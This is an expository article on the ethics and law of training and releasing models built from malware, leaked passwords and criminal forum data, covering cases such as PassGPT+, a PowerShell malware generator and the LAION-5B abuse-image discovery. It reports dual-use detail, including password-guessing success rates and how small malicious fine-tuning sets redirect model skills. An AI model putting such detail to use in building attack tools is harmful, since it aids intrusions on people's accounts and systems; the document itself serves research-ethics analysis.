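# Norms for Training and Publishing Models on Malicious or Criminal Data

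## Malicious data and the models trained on it

Security researchers learn about attackers largely from malicious programs, code that exploits software flaws, stolen password lists and posts on criminal forums. A hostile corpus is a collection of such data, made by or for attackers or criminals, or stolen by them. Analysts have collected this material for decades, and research groups can now also train models on millions of samples of it. The resulting models may detect attacks, imitate them, or both. The norms for such projects come from law, ethical review, professional custom and the rules of hosting companies, and most of them were developed for datasets and exploits rather than models.

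Malicious data is not always stolen. *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues, 2017) reserves the term "illicit origin" for data obtained by exploiting a vulnerability, disclosed accidentally by its owner, or leaked by an insider without authority. A virus that its victim uploads to a scanning service meets none of these conditions, and neither does a post on a public forum. The origin of data is therefore a separate matter from what a person could do with it. A stolen customer database can seriously harm the customers although it contains no executable code, and a lawfully obtained virus can disable a hospital's network even if it identifies nobody.

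### Kinds of hostile corpora

Malware circulates as binaries, the compiled files that a machine executes, and as source code, the text that a programmer wrote. The current reference collection of binaries is *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), drawn from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products. It covers 3,238,315 files, roughly half of them malicious. *EMBER2024* labels a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and benign if none did on a scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. Source code is rarer and easier to modify. Thomas and colleagues recount that after the code of Mirai, a program that hijacks internet-connected devices, became public in 2016, many new networks of hijacked devices built on it began operating.

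Exploit code takes advantage of a flaw in software. The Exploit Database, maintained by the training company OffSec, is a free public archive of exploits, including proof-of-concept code that shows a vulnerability can be used. According to OffSec's *About The Exploit Database*, the archive is intended for penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, and vulnerability researchers. Much of it comes from direct submissions and public mailing lists.

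Leaked passwords are the standard example of stolen research data. Intruders took the RockYou list from a maker of social-network applications in 2009, and researchers still train on it. *PassGPT+* (2026), which presents a password model, uses RockYou and a 2020 leak called ignis-10M, and describes both as publicly available. Leaks of whole databases expose much more than passwords. The files that attackers published from the crowdfunding site Patreon in 2015 included private messages, email addresses and the site's source code.

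The largest collection of crime-forum text is CrimeBB, which the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, a university research group, gathers with its own crawler. *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre* (Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton, 2025) reports that CrimeBB holds more than 129 million posts from 40 forums in six languages, the oldest from 2002. Some forums admit only people who have an invitation or pay a fee. For *Crime VIP* (2026), Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil spent five years copying one of these, a mainly Russian-language forum, through a single account that an industry partner supplied. An automated count of its 1.3 million posts found 214,889 email addresses and 108,107 internet addresses, so even plain text from such a forum can contain many details that may identify people. DarkBERT is a language model trained on pages from the dark web, which consists of sites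 that visitors can reach only through anonymising software.

Hateful forum text is often legal, but it raises many of the same questions about consent, exposure and imitation. The Cambridge group's ExtremeBB collection contains 71.5 million posts from 17 extremist forums, including misogynist and far-right ones. The group stores the addresses of images but doesn't download them, to reduce the risk of holding illegal content. GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from the message board 4chan, is an example of a generator built on comparable text.

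### How a model learns from the data

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. In pretraining, its developers run it over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters θ, also called weights, to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token that actually came next. The loss falls as the model gives higher probability to the text in front of it. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, specialised collection.

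The size of a malicious dataset is a poor guide to the risk of a model trained on it, because even a small one can redirect skills the model acquired from ordinary code. In *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters on 1,944 samples of malicious code for PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows, each paired with a plain-language description. At the average lengths they report, the dataset comes to about a million tokens. Two of their base models had been pretrained on 2 trillion and 5.5 trillion tokens, so the malicious data made up less than a millionth of what those models trained on. Yet in preliminary tests, the unmodified models were not accurate enough to write working PowerShell malware.

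### Classifiers and generators

A classifier takes an input and returns a label or a score. Joyce and colleagues reduce each file to a list of up to 2,568 numbers, such as its size, the layout of its sections and the presence of certain text patterns, and train sets of decision trees on those lists. Their main detector catches 94.48 per cent of the malware in later, unseen files while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the benign ones. The detector outputs only a number, so it cannot be used to write a virus.

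A malware classifier can still be of some use to an attacker, who can alter a malicious file until its score drops. *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification* (2026) presents labelling malware as a defensive task but concedes that a determined adversary could try to craft samples that evade such a classifier. Research on evasion is common. Joyce and colleagues sorted papers citing the first EMBER dataset, with help from a language model, and found that 36.2 per cent concerned defence and 18.1 per cent concerned offence, a category that includes evading malware detectors. Much of that offensive work aims to improve defences, so the figure measures interest in the subject rather than misuse.

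A generator produces new text or code, and here the output itself may be the weapon. To test theirs, Pianese and colleagues ran each generated script and its real counterpart in an isolated virtual machine and recorded which detection rules each one set off. They then computed the Jaccard index

J = |G ∩ T| / |G ∪ T|,

where G is the set of rules that the generated script triggered and T the set that the real one triggered. For the best model the median was 84.5 per cent, and in 48.4 per cent of cases the two sets were identical. These are high figures for a narrow task. The prompts included step-by-step descriptions of what the script should do, and the researchers had switched off the machine's defences, so the experiment measured writing to a specification. It did not test whether the model could plan an attack or get past a working security product.

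The boundary depends on what a model can output, whatever its makers intend it for. Decision trees trained to recognise malware can do nothing else, but a language model fine-tuned for the same job can still generate text, and anyone who obtains its weights can prompt or retrain it for other purposes. The argument that a model is only a classifier is therefore strong for releasing the EMBER2024 models and much weaker for releasing a language model.

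### Four acts that need separate justification

A project on malicious or criminal data can involve holding the data, training on it, sharing it, and releasing the resulting model. These acts expose different people to harm. Holding a leaked database endangers the people named in it if the researcher's own security fails. Training creates a model whose abilities may be hard to predict. Sharing the data increases the number of places it can leak from. Releasing the model affects anyone it might be used against, including people who aren't in the data.

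Published projects differ in what they release. Joyce and colleagues released 14 trained classifiers along with file fingerprints, labels and extracted features, but withheld the files themselves. Researchers with access to VirusTotal can fetch the files using the team's published code. In the PowerShell project, Pianese and colleagues put their dataset of working malicious scripts on the public site Hugging Face, but their list of contributions includes no fine-tuned weights. Withholding the weights offers limited protection in that case, since anyone can repeat the training with the public dataset and the same freely available base models.

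The researchers also fine-tuned a fourth model, whose licence forbids generating malicious code and makes no exception for research. They trained and ran it on Leonardo, a European supercomputer, and withheld the model's name, its output and the code they used to train it. Withholding these addresses concerns about publication, but the decision to train the model needs a separate justification.

Developers may need to decide how to release code even when they have no model weights to release. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) describes DarkBot, a system that extracts intelligence from crime forums. Because DarkBot runs on publicly available models, its developers have no weights of their own to protect. They share the code and prompts on request with applicants who describe their intended use and discuss its ethics.

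### Why weights are neither a copy nor independent

A list of leaked passwords contains only passwords that were stolen, but a model trained on the list can also help an attacker guess the passwords of people whose data never leaked. The model learns entirely from the stolen passwords to assign a probability to every possible string. It gives high probabilities to passwords that thousands of people chose, and smaller ones to strings that follow the same habits but never appeared in the list. PassGPT, a language model that Rando, Perez-Cruz and Hitaj (2023) trained on leaked passwords, guessed twice as many previously unseen passwords as earlier methods based on generative adversarial networks.

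The malware generator behaves similarly. Its scripts often differed in wording from the real samples but did much the same things when run. Such results suggest generalisation, but they do not rule out memorisation, in which a model retains training text closely enough that someone can extract it. Pianese and colleagues consider the risk that the test samples were in their base models' pretraining data negligible. They argue that removing obfuscation, the deliberate scrambling that hides what code does, created text on which no public model had been trained. This reasoning is doubtful because many of the scripts came from public code repositories and well-known attack toolkits, and Revoke-Obfuscation, the existing detection tool that the team used, flagged only a quarter of the raw collection as obfuscated. The rest may already have been online in readable form.

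Norms for datasets are hard to apply to the models trained on them. A custodian can delete one person's row from a database, or disarm a malware sample so that it no longer runs. Neither remedy has a simple equivalent for a trained model, because no single weight corresponds to a row or a sample.

### The institutions involved

An ethics board is a committee that reviews an institution's research before it begins. Americans call it an institutional review board (IRB); elsewhere it is usually called a research ethics board (REB). The boards grew out of medicine, in response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left men with syphilis untreated. The Belmont Report of 1979 set out principles for research on people, and US federal rules later required board review for government-funded research of that kind. Those rules define a human subject as a living individual about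 whom a researcher obtains either data through intervention or interaction, or identifiable private information. A malware binary usually involves no such individual, so a board may conclude that a project on binaries is outside its remit. Boards have a mixed record with security research.

*The Menlo Report* (2012), which David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally led for a working group funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapted the Belmont principles to computing. Its main change was to ask whether research could harm humans, in place of whether it has human subjects. It has four principles:

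- Respect for persons: people take part voluntarily and with informed consent, and researchers also consider those whom the work affects without studying them. Consent to one use is not consent to another. By that reasoning, permission to read forum posts for a study would not extend to training a model on them. Where asking everyone is impracticable, as with millions of leaked accounts, a board can waive consent under set conditions.
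- Beneficence: researchers assess harms and benefits systematically, then reduce the one and increase the other. Pianese and colleagues invoke this principle when they conclude that helping defenders outweighs the marginal risk of their work, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. Theirs is a judgement, with no measurement on either side.
- Justice: burdens and benefits fall fairly, and researchers do not pick a population merely because it is convenient. Leaked data sits uneasily with this, since its "participants" are whoever happened to be hacked.
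- Respect for law and public interest: researchers check which laws apply, are open about methods and results, and answer for what they do. Openness favours making data available, though the working group wanted controls on that access in proportion to the harm it could cause.

The report is guidance and has no means of enforcement. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, point out that the Department of Homeland Security has since archived it without a replacement. Security conferences still refer authors to it.

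Those conferences now review research ethics themselves. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the field's four leading venues, has a research ethics committee that examines papers flagged during peer review. USENIX Security, another of the four, has required every submission since 2025 to discuss its ethics. A committee of this kind sees a paper only after the researchers have collected the data and trained the model, so it can refuse publication but cannot prevent the experiment.

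Model-hosting sites such as Hugging Face store datasets and weights for others to download. A host can let anyone download, run and modify the weights, or restrict access to approved applicants. The host may be the only institution that a hobbyist or small company deals with, since neither needs a university's approval or a conference's acceptance to upload a file.

Responsibility for a single project is thus split among bodies that see it at different stages, and some projects go through only one of them. It is unsettled which norms should govern a model trained on malicious data for defence or study. Rules for sensitive datasets control who holds a copy, while rules for exploits rely largely on delaying publication so that a fix can come first. A trained model can leak like a dataset and be used like an exploit, but no software vendor can issue a patch for it.

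## Arguments for and against using stolen or criminal data

Most researchers who work with stolen data had no part in the theft and download a copy after someone else has posted it. Supporters point out that criminals already have the files, so refusing to use them hinders only defenders. Opponents reply that the people in the data never agreed to take part, and that academic demand could encourage more thefts. The law limits this research but does not settle the argument. Ienca and Vayena (2021), in *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?*, regard such studies as lawful on their face but still in need of an ethical justification.

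### Five common justifications

In 2017 Thomas and colleagues examined how researchers had defended using such data in published papers. They started with papers they already knew, added others from searches, and followed citations to and from those papers. They describe this selection as subjective. The sample covers password lists, malware source code, forum databases, and political leaks such as Edward Snowden's files from the US National Security Agency. For each paper, they recorded which harms, safeguards and benefits the paper discussed and how it justified using the data.

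Of the 28 papers, 12 had a section on ethics. Two had approval from an ethics board, two had an exemption, and 24 did not mention a board. Both approvals were needed because the researchers were also running surveys or other studies of people, so no paper reported that a board had approved the use of stolen data alone. One exemption was based on the claim that the data contained no personally identifiable information, although it included email and internet addresses.

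These figures probably make the field at the time look more attentive to ethics than it was, since Thomas and colleagues selected papers partly because they discussed ethics. On the other hand, a paper that does not mention a board may still have been reviewed by one. The counts also predate the ethics requirements that security conferences have since introduced.

Five justifications recurred, and each needs something more in order to succeed:

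- Not the first: other researchers have published peer-reviewed work on the same data. Thomas and colleagues call this a poor argument. It needs the earlier work to have been ethical by current standards, and the new project to do the same thing with the data.
- Public data: anyone can download the files. This establishes only that researchers can get the data. They may still do fresh harm with it, for instance by working out who an anonymous user is, so they also need to show what their analysis could reveal.
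- No additional harm: the damage happened when the data leaked, and research adds little or nothing to it. For this to hold, researchers must identify nobody and may need to store the files securely. The argument fails outright for images of child abuse, where every viewing counts as further abuse of the victim.
- Fighting malicious use: criminals already exploit the data, so defenders must study it too. This needs the research to prevent or reduce harm without creating a greater one.
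- Necessary data: the research is impossible without it. Thomas and colleagues think this might be a good justification, provided that the work has enough public benefit and adds no harm.

The arguments that stolen data is necessary and that using it helps fight criminals both depend on how much harm the research does, so the claim that the research does no additional harm supports them too. Researchers nevertheless relied heavily on the weaker arguments. Of the five password papers in the sample, four pointed out that the data was public and three that others had used it before, while only one argued that the stolen data was necessary.

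### The Carna scan and the Patreon leak

In 2012 an anonymous person took control of about 420,000 devices that still had their default passwords. The person used this network, known as the Carna botnet, to scan every address in IPv4, the numbering system that most of the internet then used, and published the results. Building the botnet was a crime, but several research groups used the data.

The CERT security team at Carnegie Mellon University explained how to analyse the scan, noting some ethical issues but finding no personal or classified information in it. CAIDA, an internet measurement group, studied only the probes that had reached its own block of unused addresses. Malécot and Inoue took a similar approach, then noticed that because the probes came from the hijacked devices, their records amounted to a list of machines that anyone could break into. They kept the addresses confidential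 while they looked for an ethical way to handle them. Thomas and colleagues could not reach the pair to ask whether they had found one. In 2016 the Mirai botnet spread by guessing passwords on the same kind of remote login service, so keeping the addresses confidential had avoided one harm but had not removed the underlying danger.

The case for needing the Carna data was weak because, when it appeared, researchers could lawfully run their own scans and get better technical results. The data might be needed only for comparisons with the internet of 2012, which can no longer be scanned, and its faults undermine even that use. Krenc, Hohlfeld and Feldmann analysed the data, documented many of these faults, and concluded that the scan had been unethical because it contributed nothing technically.

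*The Ethics of Using Hacked Data* (Poor and Davidson, 2016) describes a plan to study the crowdfunding site Patreon by copying its public pages with an automated script. The researchers could not find a way to list every project, and the company did not answer their email. Then, in October 2015, hackers published about 15 gigabytes of data from the site, including the project records the researchers wanted, many of which had been public before the attack.

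At first the two disagreed. One thought the leak was now like a newspaper archive, while the other listed ethical criteria that using it would not meet. They asked the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers, whose ethics guidance did not directly cover the situation. The members reached no consensus, but nobody said they would use the data without reservations.

One group of researchers considered using leaked data and decided against it. The arguments for using it were that the data was public, their work might do good, and they had no other way to get it. However, they could not reliably separate public from private information in the files, and they might read private messages while cleaning the data. Users had expected privacy and had not consented, and using the leak might also lend legitimacy to the crime. The researchers wanted the data but did not need it, since they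 could collect other data ethically.

Whether they needed the leak depends on the question they were asking. A study of every project on Patreon did need it, whereas a study of crowdfunding could use other sites. By their own account, a partial copy of the site would have left them unsure of their conclusions, so they lost something by not using the leak. Researchers can make almost any dataset necessary by framing their question narrowly enough, which is a reason for someone else to check their claims of need.

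Both datasets came from computer crimes, and both had at least a partial lawful substitute. The main difference was that Patreon's data included private correspondence, while Carna's described machines. But Malécot and Inoue's discovery shows that data about machines can also endanger their owners, and that researchers may notice the danger only after they have begun their work.

### Whether the theft still matters

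A 2012 workshop panel set out most of the positions in this debate. *It's Not Stealing If You Need It*, by Egelman, Bonneau and colleagues, records the views of four panellists. Joseph Bonneau, who had used leaked passwords in his own research, thought the scientific potential of the data was too large to ignore. He wanted researchers to follow the ethics of lawful hacking by doing no harm, telling the affected company, submitting their plans to outside review and altering the data to prevent misuse, for example by removing usernames.

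Sonia Chiasson would accept using stolen data only where no harm to the victims was conceivable, and she rejected trading the interests of a few victims for a greater good. She also suggested that researchers might have to seek consent afterwards, using the contact details in the leak. This conflicts with Bonneau's proposal, because removing usernames and email addresses from a password list makes its users safer but leaves researchers unable to contact them for consent.

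David Dittrich, who sat on a university ethics board, argued that private data that thieves have posted online "is still private data". He thought researchers should not decide for themselves that their work is exempt from review. He warned that if researchers could avoid review by calling data public, people might steal data on purpose to supply them.

Stuart Schechter proposed a test of hypothetical consent. Researchers should proceed only if they can reasonably expect that the great majority of the people in the data would agree to the study, and if its social benefits outweigh its drawbacks. In one of his examples, researchers train an algorithm on thousands of stolen medical records to predict a degenerative mental illness. Anyone could then run it on the same records and learn which undiagnosed patients were likely to have the disease, information that the records themselves did not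 contain.

Schechter's test works better for research on victims than on offenders. Few members of a crime forum would agree to a study that might help the police, so taken literally, the test would rule out much of the research on criminals. Thomas and colleagues cite the British Society of Criminology's standard, which allows covert research where the ends might justify the means.

Later writers moved from individual arguments to procedures. Ienca and Vayena presume that researchers should not use hacked data, but allow exceptions depending on how researchers process it and how valuable the study is to society. They set six ethical and procedural requirements. They compare hacked data to the results of Nazi medical experiments, which later scientists did not help produce but still had to decide whether to use. An interview about their paper, the ETH Board's *We have to ask ourselves what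 to do with hacked data*, adds that individual researchers should not make this decision alone.

In *Analyzing the Ethical Implications of Research Using Leaked Data*, Boustead and Herr advise researchers to consider how the data first became public. This would distinguish an insider who exposes wrongdoing from a thief who dumps a customer database. This advice is harder to apply to passwords, which often reach researchers through several intermediaries. *PassGPT+* uses a copy of the RockYou list from Kaggle, a dataset-sharing site, and 2020 passwords from a public code repository. Other password researchers use compilations that merge leaks from many sites, each with its own history.

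*Ethical Conundrums* (Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton et al., 2025) describes how a team persuaded the ethics board at Victoria University, Australia, to approve a study of data that hackers had taken from platforms associated with far-right violent extremists. Australia's national rules let ethics boards waive consent under nine criteria, but they do not mention hacked data, so the team organised its account around Ienca and Vayena's requirements. It also weighed the precedent of Ashley Madison, a dating site for affairs. Hackers exposed the site's users in 2015, which led to broken relationships, suicides and, in countries that ban homosexuality, imprisonment.

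This was one project at one university, and the public interest in understanding violent extremists is unusually easy to explain. Still, Waldek and colleagues want the Association of Internet Researchers to adopt the six requirements in its guidelines. The University of Wolverhampton's *Toward Ethical Research Using Datasets of Illicit Origin* similarly summarises the work of Thomas and colleagues as guidance for staff.

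### A model trained on leaked passwords

A website normally stores a hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. An attacker who steals the hashes can guess a password, hash the guess and look for a match, as many times as their computers allow. An attacker at a login page gets far fewer attempts. Both attackers succeed sooner if they try likely passwords first, so a model that ranks passwords by probability is useful for breaking into accounts. A password strength meter can use the same ranking to warn a user who is about to choose a weak password.

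Older password-cracking programs such as Hashcat take a list of words or known passwords and apply human-written rules, like adding digits or swapping letters for symbols. PassGAN (Hitaj et al., 2019) instead learned patterns from the leaked RockYou passwords. It is a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces imitations and another is trained to distinguish them from real examples. PassGPT later used a language model instead, which predicts a password one character at a time.

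PassGPT+, from 2026, begins with GPT-2, a small language model that had already learned from ordinary web text, and fine-tunes it on about 9.5 million RockYou passwords. Training took 30 hours on one consumer graphics card. The researchers measured success by the match rate

M = |G ∩ T| / |T|,

where G is the set of distinct passwords that the model generates and T is a set of real passwords held back from training. With 100 million guesses, PassGPT+ found 22.53 per cent of the held-back passwords. The published figures for PassGPT and PassGAN are 19.37 and 6.73 per cent.

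Of the five justifications, "not the first" only partly fits a password-guessing model. It is true of the data, since password researchers have used RockYou for well over a decade. But much of the early work measured how people choose passwords or tested password rules, which is a poor precedent for building a better guesser. The argument is weaker still for models that use the data in new ways. In *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, Li and Wang (2026) trained a model called KNNGuess on pairs of passwords belonging to the same person, which they found by matching email addresses across leaks from different sites. Earlier teams had done this too, but the matching links accounts that no single leak had connected.

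Public availability does not determine how researchers should treat the data. Li and Wang acknowledge that their datasets are publicly available and widely used, but say they treat them as private. They deleted the email addresses after matching, kept the files on computers with no internet connection, and deleted the processed data when they had finished. These steps reduce the risk of a second leak but do not affect what the trained model can do.

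The argument from fighting criminals is more substantial, because a good strength meter needs a realistic picture of how attackers guess. Password researchers differ, though, on what they should release:

- Li and Wang released their trained model as a strength meter. It takes a leaked password and a proposed new one, and estimates how many guesses would lead from one to the other.
- Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoPE*, also built a meter, from a model that sends different kinds of password to specialised sub-models. They promise to publish the code needed for reproduction, with strict licensing and guidance on ethical use, and say that they do not redistribute the leaked datasets beyond what research requires.
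- Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues (2025), in *MAYA*, compared six password models on eight leaks and published their code and data. Their stated aim is to let other researchers compare such models consistently.
- The PassGPT+ team chose a licence for academic research, meant for defensive auditing. A licence may restrain a company, but a criminal has little reason to obey it.

Releasing a password strength meter can help attackers. According to *On the Account Security Risks Posed by Password Strength Meters* (2025), meters that learn from leaks tend to give higher probabilities to the passwords they trained on, which an attacker can use to identify those passwords. The attacker can then skip them when attacking accounts that rely on the meter. Defenders can also use leaked data without any model. Thomas and colleagues praise Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their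 details have leaked without revealing passwords. They contrast it with LeakedSource, which sold access to similar data until it was shut down. However, a lookup service cannot warn people about a weak password that has never leaked.

Necessity is the best of the five arguments for training password models on stolen data. People who invent passwords for a study may not behave as they do with real accounts, and companies rarely share real passwords, though Poor and Davidson mention that researchers persuaded Yahoo to release password frequency data for 70 million users in a form designed to protect them. These frequencies measure how unevenly people choose passwords, but a model that generates guesses has to learn from the passwords themselves.

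General-purpose language models have not offered an easy way to avoid using leaked passwords. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) tested several and found them poor at guessing passwords. *Multilingual AI-Driven Password Strength Estimation with Similarity-Based Detection* (2026) used ChatGPT to generate the training lists instead, but the researchers still needed leaked passwords to test the result, 7,675 from an Indian leak and 11,356 from an English-language one.

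A project that needs some stolen passwords does not necessarily need all of them. Corrias and colleagues trained their models on samples of different sizes. FLA, a neural network from 2016, guessed 56.13 per cent of the RockYou test passwords after training on one million passwords and 60.47 per cent after training on ten million, a gain of about four percentage points. PassGPT improved much more, from 30.98 to 48.85 per cent, but still guessed fewer than the older model. A team that wants to estimate password strength should explain why it needs a new model and how much data that model requires.

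### Guesses that were not in the leak

Researchers first used the claim of no additional harm to defend studying lists of leaked passwords. Kelley and colleagues argued in 2012 that research on passwords that were already public did not increase the harm to users, as long as nobody tried to connect the passwords with real identities. This argument is persuasive for a table of statistics, but less so for a model that generates password guesses, because it can guess passwords that were not in the leak.

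*PassGPT+* measures this directly. It tested a model on about 2.38 million passwords from the 2020 leak, excluding any that appeared in RockYou. Without further training, the model found 17.72 per cent of them, or roughly 422,000, in 100 million guesses. Somebody who had only the RockYou list could not have found any of these by reading it. The test exposed nobody new, since those passwords had also leaked, but the model could presumably do the same against accounts that have never leaked.

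In their discussion of risks, the researchers say that using familiar public datasets means they add no new attack capabilities "against any specific user population". Elsewhere they warn that an attacker with a model of one old leak "retains meaningful effectiveness eleven years later". These statements are compatible only because the first is limited to a "specific" population. The model is not aimed at any one group, but it weakens the protection of anyone who chooses passwords in the usual ways.

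One reply is that attackers could already do this with Hashcat, a free tool that also produces passwords that were not in its list. At 100,000 guesses, Hashcat did slightly better than PassGPT+ on the RockYou test. At ten million, Hashcat found 4.65 per cent and PassGPT+ found 5.66 per cent, about a fifth more. Corrias and colleagues likewise found that Hashcat beat every neural model except FLA on their smallest datasets. By this standard, the added harm is real but modest, at least for attacks on large numbers of accounts at once.

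Some figures for generalisation can overstate what a model adds to its training data. In tests by Corrias and colleagues, FLA trained on RockYou guessed 30.10 per cent of the passwords from a Russian email service and 18.71 per cent of those from a Chinese shopping site. But they first removed from the training data any password that was also in the test set. A common password such as "123456" could therefore count as a successful guess, even though anyone with the original leak could have read it there. The *PassGPT+* test on the 2020 leak avoids this problem and is better evidence of what a model adds.

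The argument that similar tools already exist is less reassuring for attacks on individuals. Given one leaked password, Li and Wang's model guessed another of the same person's passwords within 100 attempts for 25.40 per cent of ordinary users and 10.26 per cent of those they class as security-savvy. On average it did about 18 per cent better than the two strongest earlier models. Li and Wang say that NIST, the US standards agency, recommends allowing 100 attempts over 30 days, and that the largest websites allow more than that in a single day. *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, by Zou, An and Wang, reports that their model guessed the passwords of between 12.54 and 31.63 per cent of ordinary users within 100 attempts when it had personal information about them.

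It is hard to argue that the harm to these people has already happened. A breach exposed one of their passwords, and the model helps an attacker use it to guess a different password they use elsewhere. In Schechter's medical example, a model likewise infers a secret that the stolen records did not contain. Memorisation is a separate risk. *Leaking LoRa* (2025) recovered 37 of 200 passwords from a fine-tuned language model. Preventing memorisation, however, would not stop a model from guessing new passwords.

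Developers cannot simply remove a password model's ability to guess unseen passwords, because a strength meter needs the same probabilities to recognise weak passwords that nobody has leaked yet. The "no additional harm" argument can therefore justify keeping a leaked list securely and publishing statistics about it, and perhaps training a model that never leaves the laboratory, but it does not cover releasing a working generator. A team that releases one needs to argue that it adds little harm beyond what existing tools already allow, and that the benefit to defenders outweighs that harm. To support this, the team would have to compare its model with Hashcat and FLA at the same number of guesses, and show that websites will use the resulting meter.

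## Laws on holding, training on and sharing the data

Researchers usually treat legal compliance as a minimum and add ethical duties to it. This works fairly well for malware, because the main offences depend on what a person intends or believes, but poorly for child sexual abuse imagery, where strict rules on the images have kept AI developers from testing their own safeguards. Thomas and colleagues accept that research may occasionally be illegal but still ethical. In such cases, they consider an ethics board's approval essential and advise researchers to be open about what they are doing, accept the consequences and press lawmakers to change the rule.

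Most of these laws restrict obtaining, holding or sharing certain material. Few mention training, but they still limit it, because a team cannot lawfully train on files it is not allowed to hold. Several countries' laws may apply at once, including those of the countries where the researchers work, where the data is stored and where the people in the data live. An ethics board cannot exempt researchers from any of these laws. Its approval may help a researcher show a lack of criminal intent, but that is a defence to only some offences.

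### Hacking tools and stolen passwords

The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to criminalise the misuse of hacking tools. Article 6 covers making, selling, procuring, importing, distributing and possessing programs designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, as well as passwords or similar data that give access to a computer. These acts are offences only when the person acts without right and intends the item to be used for an attack. The article expressly excludes work such as authorised testing or protection of a computer system.

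A malware detector poses no problem under these terms. A model fine-tuned to write malicious scripts, like the one Pianese and colleagues built, is closer to a program adapted for attacks, so its makers rely on their defensive purpose to avoid committing the offence.

Countries have put the article into law in different ways. Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to any "article", which includes programs and electronic data, and so presumably model weights. Making an article is an offence only if the person intends it for computer crime, and obtaining one is an offence only if the person intends it for computer crime or means to supply it for that use. Supplying one is also an offence if the supplier merely believes that someone is likely to use it for computer crime. The section has no exemption for researchers. A team with no such intent can hold malware and train on it,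 but sharing the data or the model carries more legal risk.

Under guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, prosecutors judging that likelihood should consider whether the developer made the article solely for computer crime, whether legitimate sellers offer it widely, and whether many people use it lawfully. These factors favour an established penetration-testing tool. A new research model has no lawful users yet, so its developers would have to rely on its purpose and their choice of recipients. If a paper includes a prediction that criminals will use its model, that prediction could in principle become evidence of what the authors believed, which gives researchers a reason to be less candid about risks.

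Section 202c of the German criminal code makes it a crime to prepare for illegally accessing or intercepting data by making, obtaining, selling or distributing programs whose purpose is such an offence, or passwords that give access to data. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Security professionals feared that the law would ban their ordinary tools, but the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed their complaints in 2009. It reasoned that the law covers a program only if someone wrote or modified it for attacks and that purpose is outwardly visible, not merely because it could be used for them. A tester who obtains real malware for authorised work also lacks the intention to prepare a crime.

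A separate German offence, section 202d, punishes anyone who acquires or passes on data that someone else obtained illegally, if they do so to make money or harm someone and the data is not generally accessible. It exempts acts done solely to fulfil lawful official or professional duties. The offence probably would not cover a widely copied password leak, but a company that buys a stolen database that is not public to build a commercial product faces more legal risk.

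### Collecting intelligence from criminal forums

In February 2020 the US Justice Department published guidance for private security teams that gather threat intelligence, or information about attackers' tools and plans, from illicit sources. According to the guidance, reading a forum and copying its posts without joining the discussion carries little risk under federal criminal law if the team gained access legitimately. A team may register under an invented name, but it may not use stolen login details, exploit a flaw in the site, or pose as a real person without permission.

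The risk rises as researchers participate more in a forum. Their questions to members may look like attempts to solicit a crime, and a tip or tool they offer to maintain a cover story may help someone commit one. The department therefore advises teams to agree on written rules with their lawyers before they start, keep records of what they do, and build a relationship with law enforcement.

The guidance is more cautious about buying stolen data. A company that buys back its own data without any criminal purpose is unlikely to face prosecution. If the purchase turns out to include other people's data, the company should set that data aside without examining it further and tell the owners or the police. Paying a terrorist group or a seller under sanctions can be illegal whatever the buyer's motive.

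This part of the guidance is a poor fit for model training, because a team that buys a leaked database for training usually wants other people's data. A team that only reads and copies posts faces much less legal risk. The guidance covers only federal criminal law, so following it does not protect a team from civil claims or the laws of other countries.

### Child sexual abuse imagery

Thomas and colleagues found in 2017 that laws against possessing indecent images of children generally had no exemption for research. The few defences that exist are narrow. In England and Wales, a person may argue that they had a legitimate reason to possess or distribute such an image. In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), a case about a university lecturer, the High Court accepted that genuine research could be a legitimate reason but told courts to be sceptical of the claim.

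That defence does not cover making an image, and English courts treat downloading a file as making one. A researcher who downloads abuse images would need a different defence, which covers acts necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. US federal law protects a person who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them. This may help someone who finds an image by accident, but not someone who keeps a dataset. Germany exempts acts done solely for state tasks, tasks agreed with a competent authority, or official and professional duties.

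A team can break these laws without seeking out such material, as the LAION-5B dataset showed. LAION, a German non-profit, released it in 2022 as a list of about 5.85 billion links to web images, each with a caption. Developers trained image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion, on parts of it. The list contained no image files, so anyone training on it had to download the pictures.

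In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 links to suspected child abuse images in the dataset. Outside organisations, including the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, confirmed 1,008 of them. Thiel started with entries that LAION's software had scored as probably unsafe, then used digital fingerprints to compare the images with databases of known abuse material. This method meant the researchers did not have to view the images or build their own collection.

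The suspected images made up about one in 1.8 million entries. Thiel thought the true number was higher, because many of the links no longer worked and fingerprint databases contain only images that someone has already identified. Anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had probably acquired illegal images without knowing it.

LAION withdrew the dataset at once. In August 2024 it released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations. Users could compare their copies with the new version and delete what LAION had removed. Models already trained on the old dataset were harder to deal with. Thiel recommended withdrawing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures, and the company Runway took its copy off Hugging Face in 2024, but people had already downloaded the weights.

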